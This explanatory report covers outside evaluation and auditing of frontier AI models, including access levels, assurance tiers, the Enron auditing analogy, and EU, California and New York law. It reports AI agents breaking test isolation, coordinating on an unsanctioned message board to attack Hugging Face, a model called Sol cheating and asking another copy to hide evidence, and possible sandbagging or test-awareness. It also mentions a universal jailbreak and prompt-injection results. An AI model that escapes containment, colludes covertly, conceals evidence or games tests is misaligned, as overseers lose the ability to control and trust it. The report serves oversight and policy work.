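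A little more access can save testers a lot of work. A model chooses each word by assigning probabilities to the possible words, and AL2 testers may be able to read these probabilities. Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question correctly 1% of the time. A tester who sees only its answers needs about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the correct one at least once, while a tester who can read the probabilities may need only one. This saves much less work on long tasks, where no single word decides whether the model succeeds.

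Developers have reasons to be careful, because the same probabilities can help an outsider work out a model's size and design, and testers who learn how to get past its safeguards could leak the method. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks with measures that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, records of who opened which file, and reading rooms on the company's premises.

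Some claims can't be checked with access to the model alone. For Opus 5.5, METR tried to assess whether AI was dramatically speeding up research at Anthropic. Without access to Anthropic's staff or records, an evaluator couldn't tell whether its engineers were working faster, even with a complete copy of the model.

### British and American government testers

AISI, the British institute, has published tests of models and their safeguards. OpenAI supplied a set of malicious requests about cyberattacks for AISI's evaluation of GPT-5.5. OpenAI reports that AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak, a single pattern of attack that got harmful answers across those requests. The experts also used Codex to build a scaffold that made the attack stronger.

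One such success is enough to refute a claim that the safeguards can withstand experts, so it hardly matters that OpenAI chose the requests. If AISI had found nothing, the choice would have mattered much more, because the safeguards might have failed on requests OpenAI had not thought of.

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. In September 2025 it published a comparison of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and four American models on 19 benchmarks. It found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as the American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task.

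DeepSeek lets anyone download its models, so CAISI did not need the company's permission to test them. METR has also evaluated DeepSeek models without the company's involvement. The US government had an interest in the outcome of CAISI's tests because it sees China as its main rival in AI, but sceptics can download the same models and run their own tests. They cannot do this with an unreleased GPT or Claude. Both institutes also test unreleased models under voluntary agreements with developers, and in those cases the public depends on what the institutes and the companies choose to publish.

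### Why outside scores usually run low

An outside test usually gives only a lower bound on what a model can do. According to OpenAI, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens in AISI's simulated network attacks improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. OpenAI rightly advises calling such a score a lower bound. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.5 did better on long cyber tasks with a scaffold that condensed earlier work to keep the important parts available, so a tester who left that feature out would have underestimated the model.

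A low success rate can also hide a serious ability. If each attempt costs $50 and one in 20 succeeds, a success costs $1,000 on average. Many criminals would consider that a bargain, even though a 5% success rate is a poor benchmark score. OpenAI suggests that testers report the average cost per success where a model can make repeated attempts.

Time limits have a similar effect. AISI and Apollo Research, another organisation that tests AI models, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. A tester who discovers a fault in the set-up on the fourth day of five may not have time to repeat the runs. Charnock and colleagues found that the time given for outside evaluations ranged from none before release to more than 20 business days. METR also has too few staff to test every model and says it may skip some releases, so readers can't infer anything about a model from a missing score.

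The tested version may differ from the released one. METR's observations about Claude Mythos 5.2 date from 23 September and concern an early snapshot, while its summary appeared on 9 November. Anthropic could have kept training the model for much of the 47 days in between. METR disclosed the date and the snapshot, so readers can allow for a difference but cannot tell how large it was.

Customers have even less information. *Both Columns, One Vendor* (Maier, 2026) argues that a company can change the quality of a model on its own servers using controls that buyers cannot see. A hash would identify the tested model precisely, but customers can't see which file the server is running. An evaluator could instead repeat its tests through an ordinary customer account, so that the company would not know whom it was serving. If the original model solved half of 200 tasks, chance alone would typically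 make the two scores differ by about five percentage points. A drop of ten points would therefore be suspicious, but a drop of three would not.

Some errors raise scores instead, as Sol's cheating did, and a test with leaked answers may not give even a lower bound on capability. Models also sometimes recognise that they are being tested and behave differently, which weakens conclusions from both good and poor performance.

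### Six days at OpenAI

A real incident can provide evidence that no planned test would have produced. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the incident, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026).

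METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a multi-day attack that agents coordinated on a shared, unsanctioned message board. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but according to InfoQ, roughly 700 of them found a way to communicate.

InfoQ also reports that the agents pursued goals they could not have achieved separately. Most capability tests run one agent at a time, so they would have missed this however large their budget. Claims about what a model cannot do therefore need to state how many copies worked together in the test.

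Investigators can count the agents on a message board, but working out why the agents joined in takes interpretation. An agent's written reasoning may leave out what influenced it, and hundreds of agents may not all have had the same reason. To read one transcript from each of the 700 attackers in six days, the three investigators would each have had to read about 39 a day. They presumably had to sample the transcripts or rely on software to search them.

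OpenAI also had the records before the investigators arrived, as IBM did with Deep Blue's logs. Hugging Face's own server records could provide an independent check on the break-in itself, but not on whether OpenAI's records of the agents' messages and reasoning were complete.

Incident records also helped METR assess Sol. OpenAI told METR about misconduct by the model that it had detected during internal use, including attempts to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported this. But it warned that fewer detected incidents in a future model might only mean that the model had learned to avoid detection, and that evaluators could not rule this out with an ordinary pre-release test.

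### What OpenAI and outside testers want

OpenAI's May 2026 playbook for outside evaluators separates claims about what a model can do, whether safeguards hold, and which of two models is better, because each needs a different set-up. OpenAI advises testers to use the strongest scaffold available when finding out what a model can do, and to keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same when comparing two models. It also wants reports to state how the testers looked for cheating, refusals, leaked answers and broken tasks.

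Most of this concerns what evaluators should do. On what developers should provide, the playbook covers only part of what evaluators have asked for:

| Subject | OpenAI's playbook | Requests and proposals from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | OpenAI shares advice on getting the best results and asks for at least one run in Codex | AISI wants technical discussions with developers before and during testing |
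| Reasoning records | Available where testers need them to assess deception or awareness of tests | Charnock and colleagues also propose access to internals and further training |
| Time | No minimum | METR said it needed more for Mythos 5 |
| Publication | No rule on who may edit or block a report | METR wants the right to disclose redactions |

The request to use Codex is reasonable for OpenAI's models, since many customers use them that way. OpenAI's suggestion to also use Codex as a common scaffold for comparing different companies' programming agents is less convincing, because a company knows its own scaffold best and probably builds its models to work well in it. Testers could run every model in each company's scaffold and publish all the scores.

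### How developers cite outside tests

Companies can make an outside test sound more conclusive than it was. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 states that the model was far from replacing the company's researchers, and that internal measures did not show AI causing a sustained doubling in the pace of development. It adds that external testing "produced findings consistent with this determination."

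METR tested Opus 5.5 on five tasks through an API, and says it did not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. Findings can be consistent with a claim without giving it much support. A ten-day test that is unlikely to detect a doubling in Anthropic's pace would probably produce findings consistent with the claim whether or not it was true.

Six weeks later METR published its larger study, based on much more internal information. According to Newsroom America, METR claimed that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. The study shows how much more METR could say about the question with that information. It does not show that Anthropic was wrong in September, because it covered October and newer models, and METR says that both its own and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain how to interpret the evidence.

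Much of the evidence in outside testing comes from the developer. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR relied mainly on earlier trends and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It ran only a few tests itself. METR can notice inconsistencies in this material, but it would have to rerun some of the benchmarks to check that the scores were right. A random sample of ten would be a start. If a fifth of the scores were wrong, the sample would have about an 89% chance of including at least one of them.

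METR has also criticised a developer's reasoning. In February 2026 Anthropic argued in a risk report that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support that conclusion, which may still have been correct. Anthropic had also shown METR unpublished material, so people who had read only the public report had even less reason than METR to be sure the risk was low.

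## Who checks the evaluators: audit proposals and laws

When Brundage and colleagues published their proposal for auditing frontier AI companies in January 2026, no public body licensed evaluators of frontier models or inspected their work. Evaluators negotiated private contracts with each developer, which could decline. Brundage and colleagues want audits more like those of company accounts, in which outsiders study confidential records and publish a conclusion that others can rely on. Several members of the group work at METR, Apollo Research and similar organisations, which would probably get more work if audits became standard.

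### Verifying a claim and evaluating a system

The proposed auditors would verify claims, which means finding out whether a particular statement is true, and evaluate systems and companies, which means measuring their properties. Suppose a developer states that its model failed all 200 of the company's hacking tests. An auditor can verify this by reading the logs and rerunning some of the tests. To evaluate the model, the auditor would design new tests of whether it can hack. The developer's statement could be true even if the model can hack, because the 200 tests may have been too hard.

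Checking only the claims that companies make also favours those that say very little. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a company whose only claim is "we thought about safety before deploying this system". They found that developers had made few claims specific enough to verify, so they want auditors to judge companies against laws and industry practice as well.

They also want audits to cover the whole company. An auditor may correctly conclude that the main product is safe but miss a more dangerous model that only the company's own staff use. Or the company may give the product a new tool a week after the audit, which makes the conclusion out of date.

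### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) because some audits need more depth than others. The costs are their rough estimates, and the last column gives their view as of January 2026.

| Level | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust | Time and cost | Feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The model's outputs and reasoning, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Most of what the company says | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Yes |
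| AAL-2 | Some model internals; samples of training and test logs; safety documents; staff from several departments | That the samples are typical and nobody is actively deceiving the auditor | Months; $1 million or more | By mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3 | The internals of every model, the training data, and any decision or employee relevant to safety | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several years; several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
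| AAL-4 | All of this, plus tamper-evident records, the chips themselves and surprise inspections | That nobody has a way of cheating that the designers never thought of | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

The first two levels are meant to catch mistakes and carelessness, and the upper two to catch deliberate deception. AAL-4 uses ideas from arms control and might one day let the United States and China check each other's compliance with an agreement. Several million dollars a year seems low for multiple teams to monitor a large company's computers around the clock.

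Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for leading companies. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first AAL-1 audits. METR's October 2026 study of Anthropic went deeper but did not cover the company's safety as a whole.

### One claim at each level

Suppose a company claims that its new model, Quill 3, cannot break into a small firm's network without human help.

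For an AAL-1 audit, the auditors have three weeks. They switch off the safety filters and run Quill 3 against 60 simulated networks, and it fails every time. As in the first section, 60 failures mean that its success rate is probably below 5% with their scaffold and budget. They can report that they found no evidence of the ability. But the company's engineers may have a better scaffold, or Quill 3 may be failing on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

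At AAL-2 the auditors can rerun some of the company's own hacking tests, look for sandbagging in the model's internals, and check that customers are getting the model they tested. They also read samples of the company's logs. If Quill 3 succeeded in 5 of 500 logged runs and the auditors read 100 at random, they have about a 33% chance of missing all five successes.

At AAL-3 they can read all 500 and train Quill 3 further on hacking to see what it could learn. They also stay on, and if the company retrains the model in May, their April conclusion lapses until they have reviewed the change.

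AAL-4 would mainly help if the company were hiding something, such as a second Quill trained for hacking on chips it had not declared. If the company is honest, AAL-4 would reveal little more about what Quill 3 can do. Auditors learn the most about this claim at lower levels, when they get the company's best methods and permission to train the model. Even AAL-4 would not justify the word "cannot", because someone may later find a better way to use the same model.

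### Enron's auditor

Evaluators can depend on a developer for access, money or permission to publish. An evaluator that publishes a harsh report may worry about losing access to the next model, even if its contract guarantees payment whatever it finds.

Financial auditors have had this problem for much longer. Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in 2001 after using misleading accounts to hide its debts. According to Brundage and colleagues, it had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Andersen was therefore auditing arrangements it had helped to design, and it would have risked losing $52 million, rather than $25 million, if it upset Enron.

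In 2002 Congress restricted the consulting that auditors could sell to the companies they audited. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which sets standards for auditors, inspects their work and can punish them. These changes only partly fixed the problems with auditing. Companies still pay their own auditors, and the board's inspectors have repeatedly found careless audits and too much box-ticking. Many people also expect an audit to guarantee that there was no fraud, but auditors promise only reasonable assurance. Readers of AI audits could easily make the same mistake with an AAL-1 report.

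Brundage and colleagues propose a similar board for AI. It would be a non-profit organisation outside government, so that it could pay enough to attract experts, but a government would approve its standards. It could withdraw an auditor's credentials, or have a second auditor repeat the work with the same access. They also propose barring lead auditors from owning shares in the companies they audit, imposing waiting periods on people who move between auditors and AI companies, and standardising contracts so that companies cannot choose auditors for their lenient terms.

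Some of the proposed remedies deal with access and publication. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw a negative conclusion. The company could correct factual errors in a draft, but its objections and the auditor's replies would go on the record, and an arbitrator would settle disputes over what to remove. This is much better than letting the company block a conclusion.

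Making auditors financially independent is harder. Rules in other fields often treat an auditor's independence as doubtful if one client provides more than 10 or 15% of its income. Under a 10% limit, an auditor working only for frontier developers would need at least ten of them as clients, and there may not be that many willing. Brundage and colleagues suggest that insurers, customers, a regulator's fund or an industry levy could pay instead. Insurers have good reason to want accurate audits because they pay for accidents, but they would care less about dangers their policies exclude. There is little evidence on these alternatives, and Brundage and colleagues do not choose one, though they wanted progress by the end of 2026.

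### What developers were willing to accept

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) gives the position of this industry body's members, which are large developers. They accept outside assessment "where appropriate", as a complement to their own testing. Outsiders can check a company's results and supply expertise it lacks, for example in biology. For a model far from any dangerous threshold, they may only need to confirm selected results.

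The Forum wants assessors to receive "only the minimum information necessary", and to show that they can protect secrets before they receive any. The limit is sensible if everyone agrees on what is necessary, but auditors often don't know which document matters until they have seen it, so someone else has to decide for them. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to widen an investigation as they go.

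The two also disagree about who counts as independent. The Forum would let a company's own staff do some of the open-ended testing if they are sufficiently separate from the teams that normally assess models. Brundage and colleagues do not consider internal auditors independent enough to provide credible assurance. A separate internal team could find many faults, but a sceptical outsider has little reason to trust its favourable findings.

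### Cost, secrecy and box-ticking

The Forum points out that thorough outside testing takes a lot of time and computing power. But a $600,000 audit would cost a company with $500 million in annual revenue 0.12% of that revenue, and ten a year would cost 1.2%. A start-up with $5 million in revenue would spend 12% of it on a single audit, and Brundage and colleagues concede that some small companies might give up on launching a product. The shortage of people may be a bigger problem. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worked full-time on evaluating the safety of frontier AI, and suggest training academics to help.

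Companies already share secrets with financial auditors and possible buyers despite the risk of leaks. In a merger, for instance, a "clean team" may study confidential files on condition that its members stay out of decisions where the knowledge would give them an unfair advantage. This is a good answer for documents but a weaker one for model internals, because trials of secure enclaves with Anthropic and AISI had used only small systems that were not in commercial use. An auditor with several clients may also unintentionally carry ideas from one to another.

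The objection about box-ticking is the hardest to answer. If auditors use a fixed list of tests, companies will train their models to pass them, and the list will soon be out of date. Brundage and colleagues would set fixed goals and let auditors choose the methods. But that freedom also makes it easier for a lazy auditor to choose an easy test. The American accounting board still finds box-ticking more than twenty years after Enron. Having a second auditor repeat some audits would help, but it would cost more.

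### What the laws require

None of the three main laws on frontier AI flatly requires every developer to hire an outside evaluator. The European Union comes closest. Its AI Act requires developers to evaluate general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses one. The requirement to use outside evaluators is in a voluntary code of practice. Companies can show that they comply with the Act in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed the code when Brundage and colleagues wrote.

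According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a campaign group, companies that have signed need no outside evaluator if the model is comparable to one already shown to be safe, or if they cannot find a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts. The second exception could matter a lot while evaluators are scarce, and a company that offers poor terms is less likely to find one.

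The code requires that evaluators get "adequate" access, which can include the model's internals, its reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. Elsewhere it uses the word "appropriate", which Charnock and colleagues say may mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. They think these three meanings correspond to their three levels of access. If they are right, black-box testing could sometimes be enough, but this is their interpretation, not a regulator's.

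California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act rely mainly on disclosure. The table gives their terms as the governors signed them in September and December 2025, including changes that New York's governor had agreed on with legislators. Later amendments may have changed those terms.

| | European Union | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with over 10²⁶ operations | Large developers, defined much as in California |
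| Who must test | The developer, plus outsiders under the code | The developer | The developer |
| What the developer must publish | Under the code, summaries of its safety policy and model reports where these help to assess or reduce risk | Its safety policy, and a report with each new frontier model | Its safety policy and information about its models |
| What it discloses without a routine outside check | Full reports to the regulator | Risk assessments, and how far outsiders took part | Risk assessments |
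| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Main exceptions | Comparable safe models; no evaluator available | Fewer duties for smaller developers; redaction of secrets | Smaller developers |
| Start | Duties in August 2025, enforcement in August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

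Suppose the makers of Quill 3 publish their hacking claim in California. They must summarise their assessment of catastrophic risks and say how far outside evaluators were involved, but they can lawfully report that none were. California's attorney general can sue over a materially false statement about such risks, but would first need evidence, perhaps from an employee whom the law protects as a whistleblower. As in the Nate case, the lawsuit would probably come after people had relied on the claim. An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly outside audits from 2026, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

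A company with a turnover of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million in Europe, but at most $1 million, or 0.005% of its turnover, for a single violation in California.

### First enforcement in Europe

The European Commission gained its enforcement powers under the AI Act on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate a model itself and restrict its sale (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*), and it can fine a company just for refusing to provide information. The Act also lets the Commission appoint independent experts to test a model on its behalf. Amendments have postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028, but the Commission's powers took effect on schedule.

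The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI companies in their dealings with the office, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions.

By then the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face had shown how much the regulator depended on companies for information. Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company's blog post, according to a report in the Chinese news outlet Yicai (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

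In October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) questioned whether the AI Act covers models that escape from a test. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI had intended a closed test, but its agents attacked a real company, so lawyers could argue for or against the exemption.

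The Commission later asked both companies for more details, including how many incidents there had been and how they had changed their safety practices, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Companies now risk a fine if they refuse to answer, which gives the Commission more power than METR has, but the Commission still has to find out whether the answers are true.

Uuk also describes an open letter in which campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament complained that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. The signatories want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing use and test results. The AI Office could begin by asking for the logs behind one published score and having its own experts rerun the test.
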